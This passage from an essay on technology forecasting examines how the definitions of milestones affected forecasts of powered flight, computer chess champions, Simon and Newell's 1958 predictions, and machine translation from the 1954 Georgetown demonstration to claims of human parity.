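The requirements in the table became standard long after the 1903 flight. In 1913 Orville Wright described that flight as the first in which a machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, gone forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as its start. Each condition excludes some rival, and Orville was not a neutral judge. The British historian Charles Gibbs-Smith made similar conditions standard in books he published from the 1950s to the 1970s. He required a machine to keep flying beyond the point where the momentum of its take-off could still be helping it, and he classed anything less as a powered leap.

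### Prizes that defined flight in advance

Some people wrote down criteria before the event because they were offering prize money. The French oil magnate Henry Deutsch offered 100,000 francs for an airship that could leave Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, circle the Eiffel Tower and return within thirty minutes. One of the *Whitehead Articles* describes Santos-Dumont's successful attempt in October 1901. He passed over the finish in time, but his crew caught the airship's rope only after the thirty minutes had run out. The Aéro-Club argued for about two weeks over which moment counted before awarding him the prize. Even a rule with a route and a time limit left room for disagreement, though only over about a minute.

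In 1904, Deutsch and the lawyer Ernest Archdeacon offered the Grand Prix d'Aviation for aeroplanes. A pilot had to fly a closed circuit of one kilometre, which ruled out leaps and required enough control to turn round. Farman won it on 13 January 1908. The Grand Prix nearly passed the clairvoyance test, and its terms were not based on Orville's later account or Gibbs-Smith's books.

But the Wrights, who never entered, had flown a complete circle of more than a kilometre in September 1904, over three years before Farman. A correct forecast of when an aeroplane could first fly the course would have been three years too early about when the prize would be won. To get that date right, a forecaster would also have had to predict that the leading inventors would not enter.

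Other prize rules added requirements that had little to do with flying. The Scientific American trophy, which Glenn Curtiss won in July 1908 by flying about one and a half kilometres, required a flight of one kilometre and an unaided take-off. The magazine had offered the Wrights the first attempt, but their machine still used a launching rail and had no wheels, and Orville declined. If a forecaster had used that trophy to date the arrival of flight, the date would have depended on landing gear as well as the ability to fly.

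### The Smithsonian and the word "capable"

The most bitter dispute over who flew first concerned Langley's full-size machine. It crashed on launching in October 1903 and again that December, nine days before the Wrights flew. In 1914 the Smithsonian paid Curtiss to rebuild the machine and try to fly it. Curtiss was fighting the Wrights over their patent and would have benefited from evidence that an earlier machine could fly. He altered the wings, their bracing and other parts, and the machine made some short hops from a lake in New York State. Pessimists Archive says it barely flew even after his redesign.

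The Smithsonian then exhibited the machine as the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". The word "capable" based the milestone on what a machine could have done rather than what it had done, and the Smithsonian's evidence of that capability came from a modified machine. Orville sent the 1903 Flyer to the Science Museum in London in 1928. The Smithsonian published a list of Curtiss's changes and withdrew its claim in 1942, and the Flyer went on show in Washington in 1948. Under the contract of sale, the Smithsonian can lose the Flyer if it states that an earlier machine was capable of carrying a man in controlled, powered flight. Whitehead's supporters cite that clause as a reason to distrust the Smithsonian's judgment of his claim.

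The dispute lasted 28 years, although the two machines were only ten weeks apart. Even if the Smithsonian had been right about Langley, the year of the first flight would still have been 1903. People can argue over a definition for decades even when it doesn't affect how accurate a forecast was.

### How much of the error the definition explains

Definitions that require a piloted and controlled machine put the first flight somewhere from 1903, when the Wrights flew, to 1908, when Farman flew his official circuit, a range of about 5 years. If Ader's hop of 1890 also counts, the range is 18 years.

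Wilbur Wright's forecast pointed to 1951 at the earliest, which was more than four decades too late whichever flight counts as the first. The timing error is −48 years measured against 1903, −43 against Farman's circuit and −61 against Ader's hop. If Ader's hop counts, Wilbur was also denying the possibility of something that had already happened.

In 1901, Wells said that flight would very probably come before 1950, and Wilbur Wright said that it would not come before about 1951. They named almost the same year, but Wells gave it as the latest likely date and Wilbur as the earliest. Wells was therefore right and Wilbur wrong under any of the strict definitions.

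The law of total variance gives the same answer for a forecaster who was sensibly unsure. Suppose that in 1901 a forecaster considered two definitions of flight equally likely to be adopted, and that their forecasts under the two definitions had mean dates 5 years apart and a standard deviation of 20 years each. The uncertainty under each definition contributes 400 to the variance, and the uncertainty about the definition adds only 6.25. Settling the definition would have removed less than 2 per cent of the variance.

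In September 1908, while the Wrights were flying in public, the inventor Nikola Tesla wrote in a letter to the New York Times, *Tesla on Aeroplanes* (1908), that he saw little essential difference between a half-hour flight and what a more powerful machine might do. The newspaper's headline reported his view that the successful heavier-than-air flier would be different. On that reading, the milestone was still in the future, which would extend the range of possible dates. But few people adopted Tesla's standard, and none of the earlier forecasters had proposed it.

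### Why the forecasters were wrong

Newcomb gave the fullest reasons, so his mistakes are the easiest to trace. He argued from history that people almost never solve an old problem until they discover something their predecessors had no conception of. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for centuries before proving it impossible. His reasoning resembles the argument that some milestones depend on an idea nobody has had yet. The possibility was reasonable to raise, but he could not tell from a long record of failure whether flight was such a case, and he had no proof about flight comparable to the one about the circle.

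Newcomb argued from a scaling law. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold, because weight follows volume, but its wing area rises only fourfold. He concluded that small machines have the advantage, and predicted in 1901 that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and carry nothing heavier than an insect. That prediction was already hard to reconcile with Langley's model of 1896, which weighed about 11 kilograms.

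The law is correct for exact scale copies flying at the same speed, but lift also depends on speed. For a wing of a given shape at a given angle, lift is proportional to S × v², where S is the wing area and v is the speed through the air. Weight grows as the cube of the machine's length and S as the square, so v² has to grow in proportion to length. A copy twice as long must therefore fly √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster. If its shape is equally efficient, it also needs about 41 per cent more engine power per kilogram. The scaling law makes large machines harder to build, but it sets a maximum size only if engines stop improving.

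Newcomb knew that speed helps keep an aeroplane in the air, but he worried about how one travelling at several hundred feet per second would ever stop. His example had a wing ten feet square. The 1903 Flyer had about five times that area, so it could fly much more slowly. It travelled half a mile through the air in 59 seconds, or about 45 feet per second. Because of the headwind, its speed over the ground was only about 14 feet per second, roughly ten miles an hour.

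Newcomb also conceded that his law applied only to enlarged copies of one design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could escape the law by changing the design, and Newcomb agreed but did not see how. The Wrights used two thin wings with struts and wires between them, which gave a large area for little weight. When Newcomb considered whether existing technology would do, he wrote of steam and electricity, although Santos-Dumont had already flown round the Eiffel Tower with a petrol engine.

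Many forecasters also knew little about the most promising work, although the Wrights had not kept all of it secret. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, read a short article by Wilbur about the 1900 gliding experiments and began writing to Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, according to Dayton History Books. Chanute later gave a talk in France that revived interest there. In March 1904 he reported in Popular Science Monthly that the Wrights had apparently succeeded. A forecaster who corresponded with Chanute had much better evidence than one who read about Langley's crashes in the newspapers.

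For years after 1903, most people did not know that the Wrights had flown. The brothers stopped flying in October 1905 and did not fly again until 1908. Newcomb included his essay in his 1906 book without changing its conclusion, although Wilbur had flown 39 kilometres the year before. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Scientific American* did not declare the Wrights' claims beyond doubt until May 1908. Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville's later recollection that hardly anyone believed in flight before seeing it.

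The vague word "flying" made the Wrights' achievement harder for some people to recognise, but by then the forecasts had already failed. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the Wrights' reception, some who heard about the 1903 flights saw nothing new in them, because Santos-Dumont had already flown "some kind of a self-propelled balloon". Others dismissed the reports because Newcomb had explained why such flights were impossible.

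Wilbur knew as much about the Wrights' experiments as anyone, so ignorance of private work cannot explain his own error. He made his fifty-year forecast after a bad summer in 1901, when the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they concluded that a standard figure for air pressure was about 50 per cent too high, and tested some two hundred small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. By October 1902, about a year after the forecast, they had solved the problem with a glider that they could steer and balance.

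## Computer chess, a milestone defined in advance

People who forecast a computer chess champion had a much clearer target than those who forecast flight, because chess has fixed rules, every game has a definite result, and everyone in the field knew who the human champion was. If missing definitions were the main reason technology forecasts went wrong, chess forecasts should have been much better than flight forecasts.

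### Forecasts from 1957 to 1984

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell replied to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who by their account thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

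Bellman was right to doubt the date for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997. The timing error is +30 years if the ten years run from the talk and +29 if they run from publication.

The next well-known forecast was a bet. In August 1968, David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. The bet specified an opponent and a deadline, so there was little to argue about afterwards. Levy won it in Toronto in 1978 against the program CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). He finally lost a match in December 1989 to Deep Thought, a machine designed by graduate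 students at Carnegie Mellon University, so McCarthy's timing error was +11 years.

*Computer Chess* (López-Ortiz, 1993) reports that after 1978 experts again forecast that a computer would be champion within ten years, though by then they did not all agree. At a tournament for chess programs in 1982, one programmer thought it could happen within five years and another thought it would take more than twenty. Dan and Kathe Spracklen said fifteen, which turned out to be right, and a few people said never. Two years later, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. They disagreed this widely without any dispute over what "defeat" meant.

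### Ratings and trend lines

Chess ratings gave later forecasters something that Simon and Newell had lacked. In the Elo system, which the world chess federation adopted around 1970, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

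where d is the difference in ratings. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 500 raises it to 0.95. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882.

*Figure from ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) shows the ratings of chess machines rising from 800 in 1956 to a little over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year. Machines would have needed to gain about 190 points a year to meet Simon and Newell's deadline. The early figures are rough, and AI Impacts could not trace where Moravec got them, but no plausible correction would raise the average to 190.

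By 1984 a forecaster could have drawn a useful trend line. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that a program reached the rating of an average tournament player, about 1500, in the mid-1960s, and that the machine Belle passed 2200 in 1983. A straight line from 1500 in 1966 to 2200 in 1983 rises 41 points a year and reaches 2800, roughly Kasparov's later rating, in about 1998. It is easy to choose good points in hindsight, but a line from the program that passed 2000 in 1979 to Belle in 1983 also comes close, reaching 2800 in 1995.

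In 1986, Levy drew a trend line of this kind through the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985, and it projected world-champion level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess programmers and players, records that date and the results of a survey. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a tournament in Edmonton gave the year they expected a program to be able to defeat the champion. The mean was 2005, excluding answers of "never", and the median was about 2000. Levy's own answer was 2014. His trend line was 3 years too early and his personal judgment 17 years too late. In larger samples of scored forecasts, trends have also been more accurate than expert opinion.

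Levy's opinion had already changed once. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as saying in the early 1970s that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure there would be one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the forecast that people now remember best. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* credits his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* with predicting that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998, a timing error of −1. Kurzweil, writing a few years after the book, described the prediction as "by the end of the decade". He noted that in 1990 the leading machine was rated 2400 and the champion 2800. At 41 to 50 points a year, a machine would have closed that gap between 1998 and 2000, so his date was about what the trend implied. Many other people also named years in the 1990s. In February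 1990, Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported a forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years. With so many forecasts, at least one was likely to come within a year of the right date.

Deep Thought's designers, Hsu and colleagues, extrapolated from computing speed rather than time. A chess machine examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. They reported that each additional half-move of depth multiplied the positions to examine by about six and added about 200 rating points. They planned a machine at least a thousand times faster. It could search about four half-moves deeper (6⁴ is about 1,300), which would add about 800 points to Deep Thought's rating of 2600, for about 3400. They thought it might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

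The project produced Deep Blue, which won five years after that date. A player rated 3400 would have been 500 points above Kasparov's best rating and should have scored about 5.7 out of 6 against him. Deep Blue scored 3½. Its designers knew exactly what they were trying to achieve, but they misjudged both how soon they would have the machine and how much it would gain from speed.

Other experts were too pessimistic at about the same time. In January 1988 Kasparov said "No way" when a journalist asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat one ten months later. Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had won the world computer championship in 1986, answered 2000 in the Edmonton survey but moved his forecast to 2010–2020 in 1993. He had spent years trying to make his program judge whether an isolated pawn was a strength or a weakness, and he doubted that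 tactics alone would defeat a player like Kasparov. López-Ortiz, also writing in 1993, was so impressed by the long record of failed forecasts that he named 2022. Both men knew what result they were forecasting, and it came within four years.

### A game, a match or a rating

Even the chess question was not perfectly clear. When Jay Whitley put the Edmonton question to the online group in 1993, one reader asked whether "defeat" meant winning a single game or a whole match. Whitley replied that he had been afraid somebody would ask. The clairvoyant in the clairvoyance test would have needed to ask the same thing before answering.

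The readers expected it to matter a great deal whether the milestone was a single game or a match. Don Wedding forecast 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and Roy Eassa forecast 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin thought a match might never happen, because no champion would agree to play one once a machine had won a game. Deep Blue won a game from Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, the first that a computer had won from a world champion, according to the Washington Examiner. Kasparov won that match but agreed to a second, which Deep Blue won in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records. The two events that Wedding put 24 years apart happened 15 months apart. He had the right year for a single game but overestimated how much harder a match would be.

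The match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because either of two equally strong players has about a 40 per cent chance of winning a six-game match if each game is equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, argued that Simon and Newell's prediction had not come true, because IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, notes that IBM retired the machine without a rematch, and that another champion drew with another program in 2002.

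According to AI Impacts, the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006, with the program Rybka at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. The comparison is approximate because the Swedish association that rated Rybka used games between programs. If 2006 is the latest qualifying date, the dates span 10 years, from 1996 to 2006.

| Forecast | Made in | Year forecast | Error against the 1997 match | Error against the 2006 rating |
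|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | +30 | +39 |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 | +3 | +12 |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | about 2000 | −3 | +6 |
| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | −8 | +1 |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | −17 | −8 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 | −1 | +8 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | 1992 | +5 | +14 |
| López-Ortiz | 1993 | 2022 | −25 | −16 |

Simon and Newell were at least 29 years too early on any of these readings. The choice of reading matters more for the later forecasts, because their errors are smaller. For example, Levy's trend line was more accurate than his own judgment if the milestone is the match, but less accurate if it is the rating.

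The target hardly changed between 1957 and 1990, while the typical error fell from decades to a few years. Forecasters in 1990 had a long series of ratings, and machines were much closer to the target. The clear target helped indirectly, because it let people measure progress, but in 1957 nobody had any measurements to extrapolate from.

Simon and Newell's prediction also included an exception, which nearly everyone has ignored, in case the rules barred computers. Machines could not hold official titles, and Hyatt wrote in 1993 that the world federation would not sanction a title match with one. Read literally, then, the prediction might not have failed in 1967. People score it against the 1997 match because they know what Simon and Newell meant, and this shared understanding of the game partly made up for the lack of precise written criteria.

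### The other three predictions of 1958

Simon and Newell made three more predictions in the same talk, with the same deadline. They predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Because all four predictions were made together, they allow an unusually direct comparison between a clear milestone, chess, and looser ones.

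Whether the prediction about the theorem came true depends on the meaning of "discover" and "important" and on how much help the computer may have. On the most lenient reading, it came true before the deadline. In 1966 a mathematician using an interactive program called SAM to prove a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived led directly to the answer to an open problem. *Semi-Automated Mathematics*, the paper on the program, calls this SAM's most notable success, but a person saw what the equation meant. Ten years later, mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, an important theorem that had resisted proof for over a century. Beeson does not count it, because the computer only checked 1,476 cases to which people had already reduced the problem.

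Beeson dates the prediction's success to 1996, when the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. Herbert Robbins had proposed three short equations in the 1930s and asked whether they were enough to define a Boolean algebra, the kind of algebra that describes "and", "or" and "not". EQP ran for eight days and found a fifteen-line proof that they were. McCune, who wrote EQP, states in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) that it proved the theorem automatically.

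Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, concluded from the same proof that the prediction was still unfulfilled in 2002. EQP had proved the theorem, but Robbins had conjectured it. Other programs had proposed interesting conjectures without proving them, or had proposed and proved results that mathematicians did not consider important. The importance of the Robbins theorem is also questionable. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones.

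That objection does not apply to the theorems of 2026. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge says he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Colton could still object that Riemann had thought of the theorem, and a stricter judge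 could object that Alpöge helped.

The prediction about the theorem therefore came true on time if SAM's result counts, 29 years late if the Robbins proof counts, and 59 years late if only a theorem as important as the Riemann hypothesis counts. The range is 60 years, compared with 10 for chess. Yet the date that Beeson chose, 1996, is within a year of Deep Blue's match, so the vaguer prediction was no less accurate than the clear one when both are measured by the most commonly cited events. Two predictions by the same people are weak evidence, and both may have gone wrong because those people overestimated how quickly programs would improve. But the comparison gives no sign that the vaguer wording made the forecast worse, and its main effect was to allow a wider choice of verdicts.

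Simon and Newell's prediction about music may have been close to coming true when they made it. In a passage from the talk reproduced by Conversable Economist, Simon mentions that the ILLIAC computer in Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had told him the result was "aesthetically interesting". How far that falls short of "considerable aesthetic value" depends on the critic. Beeson thinks that computers met the criterion long before the 1990s, when David Cope's programs were imitating Bach and Mozart well enough to fool professors of music. Beeson gives no year, and probably no one could, because the prediction did not specify how many critics had to agree.

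To check the prediction about psychology by counting theories, somebody would have to decide what counts as one theory, and whether a theory that merely compares memory to a computer's storage is a qualitative statement about programs. The prediction failed on a strict reading, because most psychologists went on stating their theories in words or as statistical models, though much of the cognitive psychology of the 1970s might qualify on a more generous reading.

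In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This resembles the defence, familiar from other failed forecasts, that the event did happen eventually. He applied it even to chess, where the criterion was clear and the error was about 30 years. Clear criteria make it easier for other people to see a miss, but the forecaster can still decline to call it one.

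### Hofstadter and the meaning of a win

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that only played chess would never be able to beat everyone. Programs that could might one day exist, he thought, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

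He gave no date, but he was wrong about what else a machine that reached the milestone would be able to do. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, points out that the machine could only produce an extremely good next move, and could not discuss poetry, learn, or even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the individual moves and finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses, which Deep Blue could not do. A year later Deep Blue won, still without that ability. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That may be so, but since a machine could win at chess without the ability he cared about,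 winning was never a good test of it.

Anyone who had used the chess championship as a sign of general machine intelligence would have announced in 1997 that such intelligence had arrived. The forecast question would have been easy to score, but the answer would have been misleading. Hofstadter himself did not accept the result as evidence of what he had been looking for. Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think* quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Simon agreed with him about what had happened on the board, but told the New York Times after the 1996 match that the machine was intelligent, according to a post reproduced in Dubuque's *The Beauty of Chess is Skin Deep*.

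Some researchers saw the problem before the milestone arrived. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that a contest with Kasparov would not show whether machines can think. They described an old division between programmers who wanted machines to reason about chess as people do and those, like themselves, who would use whatever worked. David Wilkins planned to argue at a conference the following year that Go was a better subject for research, according to *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991). He also proposed a new kind of tournament that would stop people from tailoring a program to one game and reward programs that could learn.

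The qualities that made chess easy to score also helped a narrow machine win. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon recommended chess as a problem for computers because the permitted moves and the goal were sharply defined. A programmer could write down the whole task and let a fast machine search it, without giving it any other ability. AI benchmarks can have the same weakness. Wilkins's tournament would have kept the definite results of chess while making it harder to prepare a machine for one known task.

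## Machine translation, where no one had fixed the required quality

Unlike a win at chess, a translation can be good enough for one reader and useless to another. People who forecast machine translation in the 1950s rarely said how good the translations had to be, what kind of text they had to cover, or whether a person could correct them afterwards. Depending on these requirements, machines reached the goal in the 1960s or have still not reached it.

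### Weaver's memorandum and the 1954 demonstration

In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to about two hundred acquaintances, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested that computers could translate, but he gave no date. He would have settled for "inelegant (but intelligible)" translations of scientific text, was pessimistic about literature, and thought perfect translation "almost surely unattainable". He thought it almost surely possible to build a process that made only X per cent errors, but he did not choose a value for X or say what counted as an error.

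Weaver also suggested how a machine might choose between the meanings of a word. A reader who sees only "fast" cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but can tell if they also see N words on either side, for a large enough N. For Weaver, the practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning in "a tolerable fraction of cases", which again left the required quality open.

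On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. According to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. It used six rules and a dictionary of 250 words. To turn *gyeneral mayor* into "major general", for example, the dictionary attached the code 21 to the first word and 110 to the second. When the machine reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order.

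The linguists had written the sentences themselves and then worked out codes to translate them, so the machine was never given an unknown word or construction. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 sentences from the experiment. Most are about chemistry, and many are close variants, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal".

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact". To judge this forecast, even a clairvoyant would have had to ask which areas were important, how many languages counted as "several", and how much of the meaning had to be preserved.

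Newspapers gave the same interval for other events. Ubell (1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, reported Dostert as saying that machines able to read Russian text without punched cards were possibly three to five years away. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, gave three to five years as the time needed for IBM to build a special translating computer and for Georgetown to finish the language side. Taken together, the three accounts left it unclear exactly what was due by 1959.

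Dostert was more specific the following year. Hutchins quotes him as wanting "clear, complete statements in intelligible language" from text that nobody had prepared for the machine. Dostert accepted that the output might need some stylistic revision, as human translations do. This is the best evidence of what he had meant by converting meaning, and it is a much higher standard than conveying a rough idea of the contents.

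He also estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wrights first flew. The comparison was generous, because the computer translated only sentences written for it, whereas the Wrights could not control the wind.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

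The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1951. By the end of the decade, he thought many of his colleagues were pursuing what he called fully automatic high quality translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he judged this goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

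Unlike most forecasters, he defined what he was ruling out. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody edited the output. "High quality" meant the quality of an average qualified translator, and he stressed that he was comparing averages, since translators make mistakes too. He didn't say who would judge the quality or whether they would see single sentences or whole texts, and both questions became important almost sixty years later.

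His argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

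Every competent reader immediately takes "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel argued that they do so because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Neither the dictionary nor the surrounding sentences contain this information, so Weaver's proposal to look at more of the neighbouring words would fail. Bar-Hillel agreed with Weaver that enough context settles the meaning, but only for an intelligent reader who already knows about the world.

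Colleagues usually replied that someone could supply the machine with the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia. He called this idea "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that people infer these facts rather than store them, and that a machine might conceivably do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed how.

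The first half of the argument has held up well, since a good translator does need to know about the world. The second half depended on what researchers could imagine in 1960. Language models later learned a great deal about boxes, pens and children from text, without anyone writing down the facts one by one. Bar-Hillel treated the lack of a known method as evidence that there would never be one, which was much the same mistake Newcomb had made about flight.

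The argument also doesn't match his definition. He set the standard at the average quality of a qualified translator, but his example was a single hard sentence. To show that a machine would fall below that average, he needed to know how often such sentences occur, and he admitted that he had no idea and that a whole scientific article might contain none. A machine that mistranslated every "pen" but made fewer mistakes elsewhere could still match the human average. He replied that the machine would need a human editor as long as such sentences occurred sometimes, but by that reasoning a human translator who sometimes makes mistakes needs one too.

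Bar-Hillel was also inconsistent about how long the goal would remain out of reach. The appendix mostly rules it out for "the foreseeable future", a much weaker claim than "altogether". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific or technological material.

He was more hopeful about machines that worked with a human editor, and said that commercial translation centres using them had a serious chance of becoming a practical reality. The US government soon collected evidence on that forecast too.

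### What the ALPAC committee measured

The US agencies that funded machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to "useful target text" without human translation or editing. The committee concluded that, by this definition, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to.

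The committee drew on a 1965 test by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions. One was an ordinary human translation, the second was raw output from the US Air Force's system, and the third was that output after a person had edited it. The table compares the two machine versions with the human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
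|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also paid for an experiment on the quality of individual sentences. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, took passages from a Russian book in three human and three machine translations. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". A few machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so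 a comparison of single sentences could already favour the machine.

ALPAC printed samples of recent output from four systems. In an article on space biology, one system turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets", and another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee observed that the 1954 sentences were easier to read than output produced ten years later, and pointed out that the 1954 text was simple or selected.

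Bar-Hillel's partnership of machine and editor worked, but it did not save money. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine output and $33 for contract translation. His optimistic forecast therefore looked poor in 1966, though translators now routinely edit machine drafts.

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It allowed that success might come suddenly and recommended funding computational linguistics as a science. According to Hutchins (1996), its report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

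"Useful" was also a loose term, because the quality people need depends on what else they can get. ALPAC judged machine translation in a country where the government could already get all the translation it needed, often for less than machine translation cost. A reader with no translator and no money could make good use of a text that was a quarter harder to understand. The committee's short-term forecast was right for the market it studied, but it couldn't have been right for everyone.

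### Weather bulletins and web pages

In the 1965 reading test, people who read raw machine output understood less than people who read a human translation, but they still understood a good deal. If machine translation only has to give readers a rough understanding of scientific Russian, which is the most modest version of the goal, machines could do it by 1965 at the latest.

In 1977 the Canadian government began using METEO, a system built at the University of Montreal, to translate weather bulletins from English into French. Bulletins use a small vocabulary and a few fixed sentence patterns, so the program could produce text fit to publish. It was not quite fully automatic, because it passed sentences it couldn't analyse to a human translator. In this it resembled the programs Bar-Hillel had recommended, which would leave difficult choices to people rather than print a fluent guess.

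Free translation for anybody arrived in December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, which translated web pages between English and five other European languages. Unlike METEO, Babel Fish covered several languages and almost any subject, but its translations were often clumsy and far worse than METEO's bulletins.

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a machine had matched professional translators. They defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between a system's scores on a test set and those of human translations. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and the professional translations the company had commissioned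 scored less than a point apart.

Hassan and colleagues did not claim parity for other languages or other kinds of text. But a small or noisy test makes their definition easier to meet, because such a test is less likely to detect a real difference.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, with professional translators as judges. The judges saw a human and a machine translation of the same Chinese text and chose the better one or called a tie. Some judged single sentences and others judged whole articles.

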